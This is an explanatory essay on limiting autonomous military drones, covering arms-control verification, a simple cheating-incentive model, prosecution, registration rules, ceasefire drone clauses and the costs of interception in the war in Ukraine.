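Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

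No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly explain what goes on inside a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would apply only to the copy that an inspector examined, and the owner could load a different one the next day, as Wallach warned.

Verification matters more between rivals than between friendly states. The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate, so members report on their own stocks and campaigners check the reports. This has worked tolerably well among states that wanted to comply, but Russia and Ukraine would not trust each other under such a system. *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses game theory to argue that mutual restraint can last if each side expects the other to discover cheating and retaliate, but tends to collapse when cheating stays hidden.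 The paper rates the conditions for controlling AI as less favourable than those for past arms control on most of eight dimensions, although this is one author's preliminary, qualitative assessment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two armies agree on a ban for 120 months. A side that cheats gains an advantage worth 3 points a month until the other notices. After that the ban collapses, and the cheater is worse off by 1 point a month for the rest of the period. If the cheating takes t months to discover, it pays when:

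3t > 120 − t, or t > 30

An army that expects discovery within a year would do better to comply, but one that expects to hide the software for five years has a strong incentive to cheat.

Investigators can shorten that time by examining wreckage for signs of autonomy, such as the lack of a radio for a remote pilot in Russia's V2U drones. Someone hiding autonomy could install a radio and never use it, and this evidence arrives only after an attack. But investigators can collect it without access to the other side's factories, and those in Ukraine already do.

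Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which governments share information without accepting limits. These might include giving notice of tests or agreeing on a way to mark drones that choose their own targets. Governments would agree to such measures more readily than to a ban, but they could also ignore them much more easily.

### Prosecuting the people who launch drones

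International law already holds people responsible for unlawful attacks, whatever weapon they use. A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians commits a war crime even if software steers it. Cases where the software makes the mistake are harder to prosecute, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge. Someone who launches a badly tested drone towards a town may have been reckless without intending to hit any particular person.

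If the operators who attacked the Zaporizhzhia petrol station chose it knowing that civilians were there, a court would have little need to examine what the software did. Prosecutors would have a harder case if the operators had only marked out an area. A treaty could make such cases easier to prosecute by making it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without specified safeguards, such as limits on its area, duration and type of target. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the accused launched the weapon without those safeguards, but not what the accused knew or intended about each victim.

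Prosecution has had little visible effect on drone units at war. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. In October it reported the same pattern across more than 300 km of southern Ukraine. Most of the operators are out of reach of any court that would try them, at least until the war ends.

Criminal law works better in countries at peace. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol on large model aircraft, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man who, prosecutors say, was preparing to attack an electricity substation with an armed drone. Undercover agents were involved in both plots. The men could easily buy an aircraft, but looking for help and explosives exposed them. Nobody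 knows how many plotters avoid this mistake, and an armed group that controls territory can ignore the police.

### Registration and flight restrictions

The United States and the EU require the owners of most drones above 250 grams to register. Since 2024 American authorities have enforced a rule that registered drones broadcast their identity and position. These rules help police find careless hobbyists, but a person who builds a drone for an attack will not register it or fit a transmitter.

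Police may not find the operator of an illegal flight. In December 2018 reported drone sightings disrupted about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport, and nobody was convicted. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI stopped automatically blocking its drones from restricted zones in the United States, and it now mostly warns the pilot instead. The change removed a safeguard against accidents and careless misuse, though a determined attacker could already bypass it.

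Temporary bans on civilian drone flights help defenders because police can treat any drone still flying as a threat. After unidentified drones closed Copenhagen airport in September 2025, Denmark banned all civilian drone flights for the week of a European summit. Such bans suit a summit or a football final, but grounding farmers' and surveyors' drones all year would be very costly. There is no good evidence that registration or flight bans have reduced attacks by armed groups.

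### Drone clauses in ceasefires

The fighting in eastern Ukraine before 2022 tested a ceasefire clause on drones. In September 2014 Ukraine, Russia and the Russian-backed separatists agreed in Minsk to keep combat aircraft and foreign drones out of a security zone along the front. Only monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could fly drones there. Both sides kept flying their own, and the monitors regularly reported that their drones had been jammed or shot at.

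In July 2020 the parties to the conflict in eastern Ukraine agreed on stricter ceasefire measures, including a ban on flying any aircraft near the front. Ceasefire violations fell sharply for some months, so a clause like this can hold while both sides want quiet. The fighting then picked up again. In October 2021 Ukraine destroyed a separatist howitzer with a Turkish Bayraktar drone and said it was responding to shelling.

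A new ceasefire agreement would face harder problems. The monitors in 2014 were watching for fairly large aircraft, whereas a soldier can now launch an FPV drone from a cellar. Both armies also leave drones beside roads to attack passing vehicles. A pilot normally watches through the drone's camera and can be ordered to stop. If software decided when to attack, the drone would act like a landmine that can chase its victim, and a ceasefire would have to require each side to report where it had left such drones and switch them off.

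Drones can also help keep the peace, because monitors can use their footage to show who broke it. A clause protecting monitors' drone flights may therefore be as useful as one banning all other drone flights.

### Interception rates and the cost of each interception

Ukraine's air force publishes the results of most large Russian attacks. It reported stopping 711 of 728 drones, or 98 per cent, on 9 July 2025, and 747 of 810, or 92 per cent, on 7 September. Many of the drones were decoys without warheads, and the figures come from the defender, so the true rate against armed drones was probably lower.

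Even a high interception rate becomes inadequate as the number of drones grows. If Russia launched the 11,000 strike drones it reportedly planned to build in one month of 2026, and Ukraine stopped 90 per cent, 1,100 would still get through.

Forces with weaker defences do much worse. In the Gao airport attack, the defenders reportedly shot down only about half of the drones. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down only a few, using missiles that cost far more than the drones.

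The cost of an interception depends on how often the interceptor hits. If each one costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of stopping a drone is:

cost per interception = c ÷ p

A Ukrainian interceptor drone cost about $2,500 in 2025. If half of them hit, each successful interception costs $5,000. That is much less than the price of a long-range drone, perhaps $30,000, but ten times the price of a $500 FPV drone. Spending $5,000 to stop an FPV drone may still be worthwhile if it saves a lorry and its driver, but not for 200,000 interceptions a month.

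| Defence | Approximate cost per use | Effect of autonomy in the attacking drone |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Very little once the defender has the jammer | Greatly weakens it |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000 to $5,000 | Little direct effect |
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | Little effect, but too expensive for small drones |
| Laser | About £10 a shot for Britain's DragonFire, excluding the laser itself | Little effect, but it needs clear air and a direct view |

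Jamming is the only one of these that stops many cheap drones at low cost, and it is also the one that autonomy undermines. Ukraine stopped 711 drones on 9 July 2025. It shot down 296, and the other 415 were jammed or disappeared from radar. If jamming had affected none of those 415, Ukraine would have needed to shoot down 2.4 times as many to get the same result. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the drones that disappeared were decoys that would have crashed anyway.

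The loss would be greater at the front, where units depend more on jammers than on missiles. Both armies there also hang nets over supply roads and weld cages to vehicles, and these barriers work equally well whether a person or a program is steering the drone.

Autonomy also helps the defence. An interceptor has only seconds to catch a fast drone, and at least one Ukrainian developer can automate most of the task. This could reduce the need for trained pilots and raise the hit rate, which would lower the cost of each interception. It is unclear whether automated interception will keep up with cheaper and more numerous attacking drones.

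Most armed groups still control their drones by radio, so ordinary jammers work against them, as they did for Myanmar's army. Defenders in the Sahel rarely try to stop drones, and supplying jammers there would probably save more lives in the next few years than adding another item to an export control list. Jammers will become less effective as cheap guidance modules reach other wars.
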